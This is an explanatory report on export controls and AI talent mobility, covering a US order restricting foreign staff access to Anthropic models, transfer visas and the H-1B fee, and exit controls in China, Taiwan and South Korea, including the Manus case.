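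Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to amend the ECRA so that BIS could regulate remote access to controlled items. They argue that Congress would have little need to grant this power if BIS already had it. The bill is only indirect evidence of what existing law allows, because legislators sometimes propose to confirm a power that an agency already claims. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had advocated for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the statute. This strengthens the critics' argument somewhat. The bill had not become law by November.

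Mayer Brown also could find no precedent for using concerns about military intelligence in certain countries to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. The department could reply that hostile intelligence services recruit people of many nationalities and route purchases through third countries. That would justify some controls outside China and Russia, but it doesn't readily explain why a Canadian engineer in San Francisco would pose the same risk as a Russian intelligence officer.

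Anthropic said the government should have the power to stop releases, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process grounded in technical facts. It said the June order did not meet this standard. The Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy organisation, criticised the timing. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that set up voluntary government testing of advanced models, and the Commerce Department acted before that testing could have begun.

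### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes software for lawyers and has employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The company asked the judge to set the order aside and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it needed to build and run its platform. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026).

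Legion dropped its lawsuit, *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, after Anthropic restored access. Its law firm, Spencer Fane, reports the dismissal in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. In that piece, Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, says the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

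The case therefore ended without a ruling on the order. Anthropic negotiated rather than suing over it. Even a judgment for Legion might not have settled the position of foreign researchers, since a court could have ruled only that remote use by a customer is not an export, without addressing employees who work on the model directly.

### What it meant for foreign researchers

Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and to Fable 5 for 18 days. Moving to another office would not have restored their access, because the order applied to foreign persons wherever they were. It also covered exports to every destination, so an American posted abroad might have needed a licence too.

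The order probably hindered the repair the government wanted. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Any foreign nationals in that group could not use the model while their colleagues built the new classifier. Anthropic did not disclose in its posts how many employees were affected or whether their absence delayed the work.

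Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers at US laboratories out of their employers' flagship models. They base this on the foreign-born share of technical staff, which reaches 70 percent at leading companies. But many foreign-born engineers have become citizens or permanent residents, and under the EAR's definition they could have kept working. The share of technical staff with neither status would be a better measure, and it must be lower.

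The order also alarmed researchers at other companies, reviving fears of a crackdown on foreign AI staff, according to a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, cited in Just Security. Administration officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees at US laboratories from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of the 2 June executive order. This account comes from one outlet's reporting, and "floated" could describe anything from a remark in a meeting to a written draft. But a presidential memorandum issued a week before the Anthropic letter offered companies help with vetting personnel, which would make little sense if officials had settled on excluding foreigners.

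The government did not send OpenAI a comparable public order when it was preparing to release GPT-5.6 later in June. HSF Kramer cites reports that officials asked OpenAI to stagger the release and start with a smaller group of approved organisations. In July, Kessler fairly plainly connected such requests to the Anthropic order when he told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the voluntary process. A foreign researcher's access to a new model may therefore depend on how well their employer gets on with the government.

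Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. If the company can identify which users are foreign nationals, it could comply with a future order by cutting off only them. American customers would have much less reason to complain, and the pressure on the government to reverse the order would probably be weaker.

BIS's interim rule of November 2026 covers chips and remote access to them. It does not bar foreign employees from using or building models, so it did not turn the June order into a general policy. But the rule suggests that BIS has become bolder about regulating remote access. WilmerHale points out that BIS had previously told companies that providing computing power as a service was outside the EAR, and that the new rule makes a significant exception to this advice without waiting for Congress.

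BIS could still write a general control on models. Mayer Brown suggests it might define the capabilities that concern it and put models with those capabilities in ECCN 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. Developers would then at least know in advance which models foreign staff could not use without a licence. No such entry, and no second letter restricting foreign staff, had become public by early December 2026. But BIS sends is-informed letters privately, and the public learned of the June letter because Anthropic announced it within hours.

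## What rules apply when a developer moves an employee to an office in another country?

When an AI company moves an employee abroad, the employee needs permission to work in the new country, and the company has to check whether export law allows the employee's files and knowledge to go too. Different agencies handle work permission and export control, and approval for one doesn't cover the other. A visa for London, for example, doesn't authorise anyone to take controlled technology there.

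### Transfer visas

The US L-1 visa for intracompany transfers has two forms, the L-1A for managers and executives and the L-1B for employees with specialised knowledge. The State Department's *Intracompany Transferees*, a chapter of its manual for visa officers, sets out the conditions for both. The UK government's *Senior or Specialist Worker visa (Global Business Mobility)* explains the British equivalent. The EU's Intra-Corporate Transfer Directive (2014/66) sets common rules for every member state except Denmark and Ireland.

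| Condition | US L-1A | US L-1B | UK Senior or Specialist Worker | EU intra-corporate transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Managers and executives | Staff with specialised knowledge | Existing staff in an eligible occupation | Managers, specialists and trainees |
| Earlier work for the group | One continuous year abroad in the past three | One continuous year abroad in the past three | 12 months abroad, waived at £73,900 a year | 3 to 12 months for managers and specialists, as each state decides |
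| Minimum pay | No set minimum | No set minimum | £52,500 or the going rate for the job, whichever is higher | No less than local staff in comparable jobs |
| Longest stay | 7 years | 5 years | 5 years in any 6, or 9 in any 10 at £73,900 | 3 years, or 1 for trainees |

It is easier to move a well-paid researcher to London than to San Francisco. Britain normally requires employees to have worked for the company for 12 months before a transfer, but according to the immigration firm Total Law, this rule does not apply above a salary of £73,900, which most frontier researchers probably exceed. A developer could therefore hire someone in California and transfer them almost at once, and the Home Office usually decides applications from abroad within three weeks. A new recruit in London has to work there for a year before transferring to the United States on an L-1 visa.

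According to the law firm DavidsonMorris (2026), the British office must hold an A-rated sponsor licence, and it gives the employee a certificate describing the job. For a transfer to the US on an L-1 visa, the employer normally files a petition for the named employee with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS). A large group can instead get a blanket petition, which approves the companies in the group but names no employees. A consular officer then decides whether each applicant qualifies. To get a blanket petition, the group needs at least three branches, subsidiaries or affiliates and a US office that has operated for a year. It must also meet a size test, such as $25 million in annual US sales, which the largest AI developers pass easily.

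Time in the United States on an H-1B counts towards the L-1 limits. An engineer who has spent five years in San Francisco on an H-1B has therefore reached the L-1B limit, but a year of working abroad generally resets it.

Transfer visas also make it harder for an employee to leave for a local rival. Someone on the British visa cannot take a second job or change employers without new permission, and the rival would have to sponsor them on a different visa because this one is only for a company's existing employees. A wealthy rival can arrange that, but the process takes time, and a notice period or non-compete clause may also delay the move.

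The choice of visa can affect export licensing years later. Under the *Immigration Rules Appendix Global Business Mobility routes*, the Senior or Specialist Worker visa does not lead to settlement, the British form of permanent residency. A Chinese researcher who spends nine years in London on this visa still counts as Chinese under the EAR. On a Skilled Worker visa, which can lead to settlement, the same researcher could eventually count as British, though the ITAR would also still treat them as Chinese. In the United States, L-1 holders do not have to show that they plan to go home and can apply for a green card. Once they have one, they are no longer foreign persons.

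### When the knowledge behind the visa is also controlled

US immigration law defines specialised knowledge as special knowledge of the company's product and its application in international markets, or advanced knowledge of the company's processes and procedures. The EU directive requires specialised knowledge essential to the host company's activities, techniques or management, and officials must also consider the employee's qualifications and experience. The British route depends on the occupation, the skill level of the job and the salary, with no test of specialised knowledge.

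To get an L-1B visa for a chip designer, a developer might explain that the designer knows how the company's unreleased processor works and that few people outside the company could do the job. Some of that knowledge may be controlled technology, in which case the developer would be basing the visa application on knowledge that it needs a licence to share with some of its own staff.

The specialised knowledge that qualifies an employee for an L-1B visa only partly overlaps with the knowledge subject to US export controls. According to the law firm Proskauer's summary of official guidance, specialised knowledge need not be proprietary, unique to the company or narrowly held within it. USCIS reorganised its guidance in 2022 without changing the policy, according to the law firm Miller Mayer. A company can truthfully tell USCIS both that an engineer has advanced knowledge of its training methods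 and that no export licence is necessary, because no entry on the Commerce Control List covers those methods.

### Part 6 of Form I-129

The employer makes the second of those statements in Part 6 of Form I-129, the petition for a temporary worker. According to BIS and DDTC's *Revised Form I-129 Form Requires Petitioners Certify Compliance with Export Controls* (2011), Part 6 applies to petitions for H-1B, H-1B1, L-1 and O-1A workers. (DDTC is the State Department office that administers the ITAR.) After reviewing both sets of export rules, the employer certifies that it either needs no licence or will withhold the controlled technology until it has one.

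This requires a company to apply the deemed-export test before the worker arrives. The immigration team cannot apply it alone at a developer with hundreds of code repositories.

The University of Maryland, Baltimore's *USCIS Form I-129 Export Compliance Certification* notes that the certification is not required for students on F-1 visas or visiting scholars on J-1 visas. New graduates can work for a time on an F-1, so a developer may employ a recent doctoral graduate without completing Part 6 for them, even though the deemed-export rule still applies.

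Part 6 is also a prediction, made when the company files the petition. If a manager moves the worker from model training to chip design six months later, the company has to repeat the export analysis, but the form includes no reminder to do so. A new government order can also make the certification out of date. If Anthropic had certified that it needed no licence for a foreign engineer, it could no longer have safely relied on that certification once the Commerce Department's letter arrived.

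Part 6 leaves a further gap for L-1B workers because it covers only what the employer will release to them in the United States. An engineer moving from London to San Francisco already has the knowledge that qualified them for the visa. If that knowledge originally came from California, the company exported it by sending it to London and should have checked the rules then. Part 6 also does not cover what the engineer will know when they leave the United States.

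### The H-1B fee and the foreign office as a fallback

A developer that wants a recruit in San Francisco sooner than an L-1 allows will often try for an H-1B. The number of H-1B visas is capped, so new H-1B workers at private companies generally have to get through an annual selection first. In September 2025, President Trump added a $100,000 payment for new hires from abroad. He extended it to 21 September 2027 in a second proclamation, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (White House, 2026), but the government cannot currently collect it.

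Courts disagree about whether the $100,000 H-1B payment is lawful. According to National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026), a federal judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025 as an exercise of the president's power over entry. In June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts ruled for 20 states, finding that the payment was a tax this power did not permit and that the agencies had not followed the proper rulemaking procedure. The First Circuit, the appeals court for that region, refused in July to suspend the ruling.

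When Trump extended the proclamation in September, it was unclear whether the Massachusetts ruling covered the new version. Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee*, a law-firm alert, predicted that the government would argue it did not. Later that month a California judge blocked enforcement under the extension as well, according to Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee*. By late October USCIS had begun approving some petitions without the payment, but others were still pending after the deadline for expedited cases. The government has appealed both rulings, and USCIS has said it will collect the payment again if the orders are lifted.

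A separate proposal from the Department of Homeland Security may be worse for developers. It would charge $103,265 for certain petitions under the annual cap, according to the law firm Pabian Law (2026). *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year* (Caldwell, 2026) explains that the new fee would apply to almost anyone getting a new visa, including people already in the country. It would therefore cover foreign graduates of American universities, who mostly don't have to make the current payment. The department is also putting the new fee through a formal rulemaking, which could remove one of the defects that the judges found in the current payment.

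The $100,000 payment alone would not deter the richest AI companies, because it is small compared with what a leading researcher earns. Employers had made the payment for more than 700 petitions by September 2026. The annual selection is harder to get around because a developer cannot pay for a place in it. An executive order described in National Law Review's *September 2026 H-1B Changes* now also requires agencies to consider whether a sponsor has recently laid off comparable US workers.

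A foreign office gives the company another way to employ someone who cannot get a US visa. The recruit can work in London or Toronto for a year and then apply for an L-1, which has no annual cap and is not subject to the $100,000 payment. A company without an office in the right country can use a contractor or an "employer of record", a local firm that formally employs the person for it. Kessie's *US Courts Block Trump’s $100,000 H-1B Fee As Visa Approvals Resume* (2026) mentions both options for employers with pending H-1B petitions. Frontier developers do not publish figures on how often they use these options, but studies of other multinational companies suggest that visa limits push some hiring abroad.

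This workaround can be worse for export control than bringing the recruit to San Francisco would have been if the visa had succeeded. A recruit in London or Toronto reads the company's code over a network instead of in a building the company controls, and each transfer is an ordinary export from the United States. An employer of record is also a separate company, which may have weaker security and no experience with export rules.

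### How Britain, the EU and Japan treat know-how

Great Britain's rules on dual-use technology come mainly from its Export Control Order 2008 and a version of the EU's 2009 export regulation that it kept after Brexit. Sending controlled technology abroad by e-mail is an export, as is putting it on a server where people abroad can open it. A phone call counts if the caller describes the technology in enough detail. But when two people talk in a London office, the listener's nationality is normally irrelevant. Britain restricts transfers of technology within the country only where there is a link to weapons of mass destruction and the technology is likely to be used abroad.

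The UK government does some of its screening at the visa stage. The Academic Technology Approval Scheme requires people of certain nationalities, including Chinese citizens, to get clearance before doing advanced research in sensitive subjects. It can apply to the Senior or Specialist Worker visa, depending on the occupation and the research. This check happens before the job starts, whereas the US deemed-export rule applies each time someone shares something new.

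The EU's current dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, treats electronic transfers much as Britain does, and also covers technology described in a voice call. Its rules on technical assistance cover instruction, training and passing on working skills. They apply when a person in the EU helps someone abroad, when an EU resident gives help while travelling, and when an EU resident helps a foreign resident visiting the EU.

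The last of these resembles a deemed export but is much narrower. It depends on where the visitor lives, so a Chinese citizen who has settled in Paris is not covered. It also requires a licence only for assistance with listed items that may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Providers need the licence once the authorities have told them of such a use, and must notify the authorities if they already know of it. An engineer in Paris can therefore teach most skills to a visiting colleague from Shanghai without a licence.

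Japan has the closest equivalent to the US rule. Its foreign-exchange law requires a licence to give controlled technology to a non-resident, even inside Japan. Foreigners generally become residents once they work at an office in Japan or have stayed for six months, so for a long time the rule did not cover most foreign employees. Since 1 May 2022, under a clarification from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, it has also applied to residents under strong foreign influence. These are people who work under contract for a foreign company or government, get at least a quarter of their income from a foreign government, or act on a foreign government's instructions.

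The Japanese test does not depend on citizenship. It can cover a Japanese professor whom a foreign government pays heavily, but not a Chinese engineer with no such ties. Some people who work for companies in the same corporate group are exempt. Without these exceptions, an American parent company's staff in Tokyo could count as under foreign influence simply because of their employment contracts.

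Under all of these systems, a person who moves abroad with controlled know-how in their head exports it only when they pass it on, and by then the country they left may have no authority over them. Britain's controls on technical assistance apply abroad to UK nationals, but not to a Chinese citizen who used to work in London. The EU's controls cover a resident who advises a foreign company during a trip, but generally not someone who has left the EU for good. US-origin technology in principle remains subject to the EAR wherever it goes, but enforcement is much harder once both the person sharing it and the recipient are abroad.

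### From San Francisco to London, with a visit to China

Suppose a Chinese citizen who has never held permanent residency in another country works on model training in San Francisco. Her employer, an American frontier developer, transfers her to its London office. She still uses code stored in California, and she later takes her company laptop to China to visit her parents.

The London office must first sponsor her, confirm that her salary and occupation qualify, and check whether she needs research clearance. She then applies for the visa. No official needs to approve her departure from the United States. If she still holds a valid H-1B visa, she should keep it. Under Mondaq's reading of the September proclamation, people who already had one are exempt from the $100,000 payment, which could help if the company wants her back and the government wins its appeals.

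The first export happens on the flight, because taking technology out of the country counts as an export even if nobody else sees it. The company should decide before she leaves what stays on the laptop. Once she starts work in London, the company exports code again each time she opens a file from California. Because she is Chinese, it has to check the rules for China as well as those for Britain. Releasing US-origin source code or technology to her in London can count as a "deemed reexport" to China, the overseas counterpart of a deemed export. British law does not treat her downloads as exports, because the code is entering the country.

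Whether any of this needs a licence depends on what the files contain. The table compares ordinary training code with technology for gate-all-around transistors, which Chinese staff cannot access without a licence, even inside the United States.

| Event | Training code | Gate-all-around technology | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| She opens California files in London | No licence | US licence | The US company |
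| She carries files from London to China | Normally no licence | US and UK licences | The company before the trip; the employee by not taking files without permission |
| She logs in to California from China | Normally no licence | US licence | The US company |
| She logs in to a London server from China | Normally no licence | US and UK licences | The London office, with the US company |

Some bans apply even to unlisted items, such as those on certain recipients and weapons uses. BIS can also impose a licence requirement by notice, and Britain can do the same for unlisted items that may go to military, police or intelligence users in China. There is no reason to expect either government to issue such a notice over a family visit. But a training repository can contain a supplier's chip files, so the company has to find out whether it does before she travels.

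Encrypting an employee's laptop does not remove all the risks of taking it abroad. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, moving technology with strong end-to-end encryption is not an export if nobody hands over the means to read it. But this exemption does not apply to files that someone intentionally stores in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. An employee who takes the laptop to China also has the password, and border officials there could demand it. A separate exception covers technology that employees take on temporary trips, but it imposes security conditions and does not cover every controlled item.

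The US rules also apply if the files stay in California and she opens them from her parents' home, because the company is then sending the code straight from the United States to China. There is no British export, since the data never passes through the London office. The company can prevent the US export by blocking logins from China or suspending her account until she returns, but she could still pass on controlled technology in conversation. If officials inspect or copy the laptop, she needs to tell the company quickly so that it can work out what they obtained and whether to report it to BIS.

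When an employee travels to China, the safest arrangement is for the company to lend her an empty laptop and suspend her access for the trip. Export law may require this if she works with controlled chip technology. If she works only on training code, export law normally allows her to bring some of the company's most valuable files, so the company's own travel policy determines whether she may take them.

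## How does China restrict the departure of AI staff and their knowledge?

Most of the controls described so far apply when someone shares controlled knowledge or carries it abroad on a device. China can also stop the person from leaving. Two regulations that took effect in 2026 set out part of this system. Only press reports based on unnamed sources describe the rest, a requirement that leading AI staff get approval before they travel.

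### The outbound investment rules

State Council Order 837, in force since 1 July 2026, governs investors in China who acquire or control companies and assets abroad. "Investors" includes companies, other organisations and individuals living in China. The Tracking People's Daily newsletter issue *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* translates the order's main articles.

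Under Article 13, an investor may not take technology abroad if China prohibits its export, and needs permission if its export is restricted. The article covers knowledge people carry as well as files, so an investor may not evade the export rules by sending technical staff abroad, organising people to work in another country, giving technical guidance across the border or arranging cross-border training.

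Under the article, Chinese developers can still post staff abroad, for example from Beijing to a new office in Singapore, provided the staff do not pass on prohibited technology, or restricted technology without permission. How much the article limits an AI company therefore depends on China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies. Since 2020 the catalogue has included some AI methods, such as algorithms for personalised recommendations.

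China's basic regulations on technology trade, the State Council's *中华人民共和国技术进出口管理条例* (2001), already counted technical services and "other" transfers as technology exports. In *中国对外投资规则迎来新变化* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster interprets Article 13 as closing a perceived gap by making explicit that a company can export technology through a staff posting or a training course.

Article 13 does not cover an engineer who resigns and takes a job in London, because she is not normally making an outbound investment, but China's Export Control Law might. Article 2 of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国出口管制法* (2020) covers both transfers out of China and the supply of controlled items, including technical data, by Chinese citizens to foreign organisations and individuals. Read literally, that includes a Chinese citizen in London explaining controlled technology to a British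 employer. Unlike the US deemed-export rule, which depends on the recipient's nationality, this provision also depends on the supplier's.

Founders who move a whole company abroad are a more obvious target of the new order. Morrison Foerster describes "offshore washing", in which a technology company with Chinese roots moves its people and assets to a foreign holding structure to raise foreign capital and prepare for a sale. Article 15 sets up security reviews of outbound investments and of later transfers of the assets involved. Morrison Foerster interprets this to mean that even a deal between two foreign-registered companies may need review if it could affect China's national security.

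The fines are modest. An investor who makes a prohibited investment and refuses to undo it faces a fine of 0.5 to 1 percent of the amount invested, and the managers responsible face fines of 50,000 to 100,000 yuan each. (The newsletter's English version gives 5 to 10 percent, but the Chinese text beside it gives 5 to 10 per thousand.) The authorities can also bar the investor from investing abroad for one to three years, which would probably hurt an expanding company more.

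### The exit and entry rules

The second regulation, State Council Order 841, took effect on 15 September 2026. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives its text in Chinese and English. Under Article 4, the Commerce Ministry and other central government departments may bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have violated rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger national industrial or technological security.

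The same article allows exit bans of six months to three years for people who obtained travel documents by fraud or committed offences abroad against national security. The technology ban has no stated limit, so an engineer could in principle remain under one indefinitely.

Article 6 requires the deciding authority to give the person written notice of the facts, reasons and legal basis for the ban and how to challenge it. But the authority may withhold this notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. A case about leaked AI technology could easily fall under that exception, and the engineer might then learn of the ban only at the airport. *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (Song and Guan, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, states that the notice must come before the restriction, but Article 6 itself does not specify when the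 authority has to give it.

The scope of Article 4 is disputed. Song and Guan argue that it applies only to someone who has committed a violation, and that the authorities may not stop a person solely because of their occupation or employer. CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a note by a Japanese trade-control body, says the article provides a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if no specific export rule has been violated. The wording favours Song and Guan, since the technology ground refers to a citizen who "violates" regulations.

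The narrower reading may protect engineers very little in practice. Since 2013, Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law has let central government departments stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if the departure may endanger national security or interests, even if the citizen has committed no violation. Order 841 adds a specific ground and a procedure to this broader power.

Article 4 names no industry, and expertise alone is not a ground for an exit ban under it. Some press accounts exaggerate the change. Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, writes that the restrictions specifically target professionals in batteries, rare earths and AI whose expertise threatens industrial security. Song and Guan list AI researchers among the staff whose travel deserves particular attention, but they are advising companies on how to avoid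 violations.

Order 841 also requires travellers to give true reasons for their trips, and officials may ask for documents and electronic data to check them. An engineer who describes a job interview abroad as a holiday could be refused permission to leave for that alone. CISTEC points out that the 2013 law also lets the authorities stop foreigners from leaving China if they are suspects in criminal cases or if other laws forbid them to leave, which could include people who have broken export rules.

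### What the press reports add

Song and Guan state that Order 841 does not create a general system of exit approval, but Bloomberg has reported that leading AI staff need approval to leave. Its first report, which the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* dates to 26 May 2026, described a requirement that founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek get official approval for foreign travel.

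China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and heads of state companies. According to heise's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent*, some AI engineers at private firms already had to report their trips but did not always need prior approval. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* reports that officials chose people by their importance to China's AI ambitions, not just by employer or job title. The government has published no criteria.

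In September, Bloomberg reported that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also need approval, even for short trips (*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, The Business Times, 2026). Officials had told several people about the requirement and planned to add others over time. Bloomberg's sources did not know whether it covered the families of everyone on the earlier list. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not respond to a request for comment.

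Officials may want to know about the travel of relatives who have no technical knowledge because a relative who stays behind gives a traveller a reason to come back. Bloomberg does not attribute that motive to them.

There is less evidence for passport collection. Prior cites The Information for the claim that some DeepSeek staff "were asked to surrender their passports", but it is unclear from this wording whether the company or a government agency asked. Song and Guan, writing about public officials, explain that an organisation holding its members' travel documents is different from a formal exit ban. Only a ban puts a person's name on the border authorities' list. An employee whose passport has been taken cannot leave the country, whoever took it, but has no government decision to appeal if the employer acted alone.

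Heise, Tom's Hardware and Prior all rely on Bloomberg for their reporting on the travel approvals, so they do not corroborate Bloomberg's account. It is reasonable to believe that the approvals exist, because Bloomberg's two reports are detailed, consistent with each other and in line with the government's concern about technology leaks. Nobody outside the government can say how many people need them, how often officials refuse, or whether a refusal has a legal basis other than the general power in the 2013 law.

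The table applies the rules to an engineer, a Chinese citizen who trains models at a private company in Beijing.

| Her trip | Outbound investment rules | Exit and entry rules | Reported travel approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her employer sends her to train staff at its new Singapore subsidiary | Permission needed if she will pass on restricted technology; forbidden if it is prohibited | Possible ban if she has broken export or technology rules | Needed if officials have put her on the list |
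| She resigns and joins a developer in London | Normally do not apply | Same | Needed if she is still on the list |
| She takes a holiday in Thailand with her husband | Do not apply | Same | Needed if she is on the list; her husband may need it too |

### Manus

The best-known exit bans came before either regulation took effect. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025, a few months after launching Manus, the company laid off staff in China and became a Singapore company, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), a republished South China Morning Post story. Prior writes that the company moved partly to avoid US restrictions on investment in Chinese companies.

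Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion on 29 December 2025. China soon began investigating whether the deal broke its rules on foreign investment and technology exports.

In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from their base in Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of the investment rules and then told them they could not leave China. The Financial Times reported this, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Moving the company to Singapore had not changed the founders' citizenship, but the authorities could hold them only because they had travelled to Beijing.

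In April, the NDRC ordered Meta and Manus to reverse their deal under China's security review of foreign investment, according to Barchart's *Meta Is Unwinding Its $2 Billion Deal With Manus*. The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Meta had several weeks to restore the Chinese assets and remove any transferred data and technology from its systems. Reversing the deal was awkward because Meta had already built Manus's technology into its own products and the investors had been paid. Before the order, the two sides had discussed concessions that included the founders' departure.

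From the beginning of June, Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). It also told its own employees to stop using Manus. Stan (2026) reported that month, in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, that Manus's founders were seeking $1 billion from outside investors to help buy the company back.

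On 11 August Manus told users that it was returning to independent operation and would delete some of the data they had generated since Meta's purchase. The South China Morning Post reported that Meta was set to unwind the acquisition fully. Heise links the exit bans to the review of the deal, which suggests that they should have ended with the review. But the authorities never published the bans, so there is no official end date to check.

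Beijing recovered more of the company than of its knowledge. Meta can return shares and delete files, but Manus's staff had access to Meta's systems for about five months and presumably worked with Meta's engineers, who will retain whatever they learned about building agents. The bans on Xiao and Ji came about ten weeks after the sale, too late to prevent this exchange of knowledge, but they gave the government considerable leverage over two people whose cooperation it needed to reverse the deal.

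### Beijing's reasons and the critics' objections

Chinese officials justify the exit rules by citing people who leave in violation of them and then illegally transfer technology overseas, endangering industrial and technological security, according to a question-and-answer text that Zhitongcaijing (2026) carried in machine translation. They also mention citizens lured abroad into gambling and telephone fraud. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) lists the protection of travellers' lawful rights among the aims, alongside sovereignty, security and development.

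In Xinhua's *司法部、国家发展改革委、商务部负责人就《国务院关于对外投资的规定》答记者问* (2026), officials argue that China needed a higher-ranking law on outbound investment because geopolitical risks had grown and its older ministry-level rules no longer sufficed. They also promise to support companies that invest abroad on market principles. They describe China's possible responses to foreign discrimination against its investors as "protective and defensive", but they do not use that phrase about the clause on technical staff.

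The security argument has some force. The United States made a similar argument, about diversion to foreign intelligence, when it restricted access to Anthropic's models. Exit controls can keep tacit skill in the country, but they do not stop staff from sharing knowledge through a video call or an upload. Travel approval is therefore better suited to preventing recruitment than leaks.

Critics expect the restrictions to drive some people away. Bloomberg's September report suggests that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose between staying home and going abroad earlier in their careers. Tom's Hardware adds that Chinese researchers already abroad may not return. Officials restrict people based on their importance, so a doctoral student is free to leave but may lose that freedom by staying and becoming important. Someone who wants to keep both options open has a reason to leave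 before officials notice them.

People who leave China early in their careers take fewer secrets with them, because they have not yet worked on the most advanced systems, but China also loses all the work they would have done later. The policy could therefore protect what Alibaba and DeepSeek know today while reducing the number of people who join them in the future. This is still a prediction. None of the critics offers evidence of engineers who left because of the rules, and such evidence would take years to accumulate.

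Alicia Garcia-Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the French bank Natixis, objects in remarks that Prior quotes that a company cannot easily replace an engineer who cannot board a plane or who refuses a foreign posting for fear of an indefinite ban. Chinese companies would then find it harder to run the foreign operations that Order 837 is officially meant to encourage. According to The Decoder, investors in Chinese AI companies also warned that the Manus order could scare off foreign capital.

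The restrictions may also hinder safety work. The reports mention no exemption for protective knowledge, so a safety researcher whom officials consider important would need approval to attend a workshop abroad.

### Do democracies leave such people free to go?

The Australian Institute of International Affairs article contrasts China with Western democracies, where a private-sector AI researcher "is ordinarily free to leave their employment". That is broadly true of the United States and Britain, which restrict what people may share but do not require AI researchers to get permission to travel. Taiwan and South Korea, also democracies, impose stricter controls on people who work on designated technologies.

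Taiwan comes closest to the Chinese approach. Article 9 of its Act Governing Relations between the People of the Taiwan Area and the Mainland Area, as amended in 2022, requires some people who work on "national core key technologies" to get government permission before travelling to mainland China. The rule applies if government commissions, subsidies or investment in the work reach a set level, and it continues for three years after the person leaves the job or the funding ends. People who travel without permission can be fined NT$2 million to NT$10 million.

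Taiwan's first list of core technologies, from December 2023, had 22 entries, including chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below. An engineer at a private chip company with little public funding can do equally sensitive work without needing permission. Taiwan also amended its National Security Act in 2022 to set prison terms of 5 to 12 years for passing trade secrets in these technologies to China.

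South Korea mainly restricts which jobs specialists can take. Its special law on national high-tech strategic industries, in force since August 2022, lets companies that hold designated strategic technologies name key specialists and sign contracts with them that can bar them from joining a foreign company in the same industry for a set period. If a company fears a leak, it can also ask the government for information on a specialist's trips in and out of the country. The first designations covered chips, displays and batteries, so the law is more relevant to chip engineers than to people who train language models.

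A separate South Korean law on industrial technology requires companies to get approval before exporting national core technology developed with state research money, and to notify the government about exports of other national core technology. Taking national core technology abroad for use there is a crime with a minimum sentence of three years. But an engineer facing no criminal case can still travel abroad without permission.

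Taiwan, a democracy, also requires some technical staff to get approval before they travel, as China reportedly does. Taiwan's rule is much narrower. It covers travel to one destination, applies only to work with substantial public funding, and ends three years after the job does. The conditions are set out in a published statute, so an engineer can find out before accepting a job whether it will limit where she may travel, whereas DeepSeek researchers have no published list to consult.

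The Australian Institute's article rejects Chinese-style controls but recommends something similar to Taiwan's model. It suggests that governments which pay to train strategic talent could ask for cooling-off periods or reports on later employment. Most frontier developers rely on private money, so such a condition would miss many of the people who know the most.

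## How serious is insider risk at AI developers, and which safeguards reduce it?

Exit rules apply to employees who want to leave, but those who stay can do at least as much damage because they already have a login and colleagues who answer their questions. At least one such case has been proven in court. In early 2026, a US jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing AI secrets. The wider claim that Chinese intelligence has penetrated every leading American laboratory comes mostly from interviews with unnamed people.

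### Four kinds of insider

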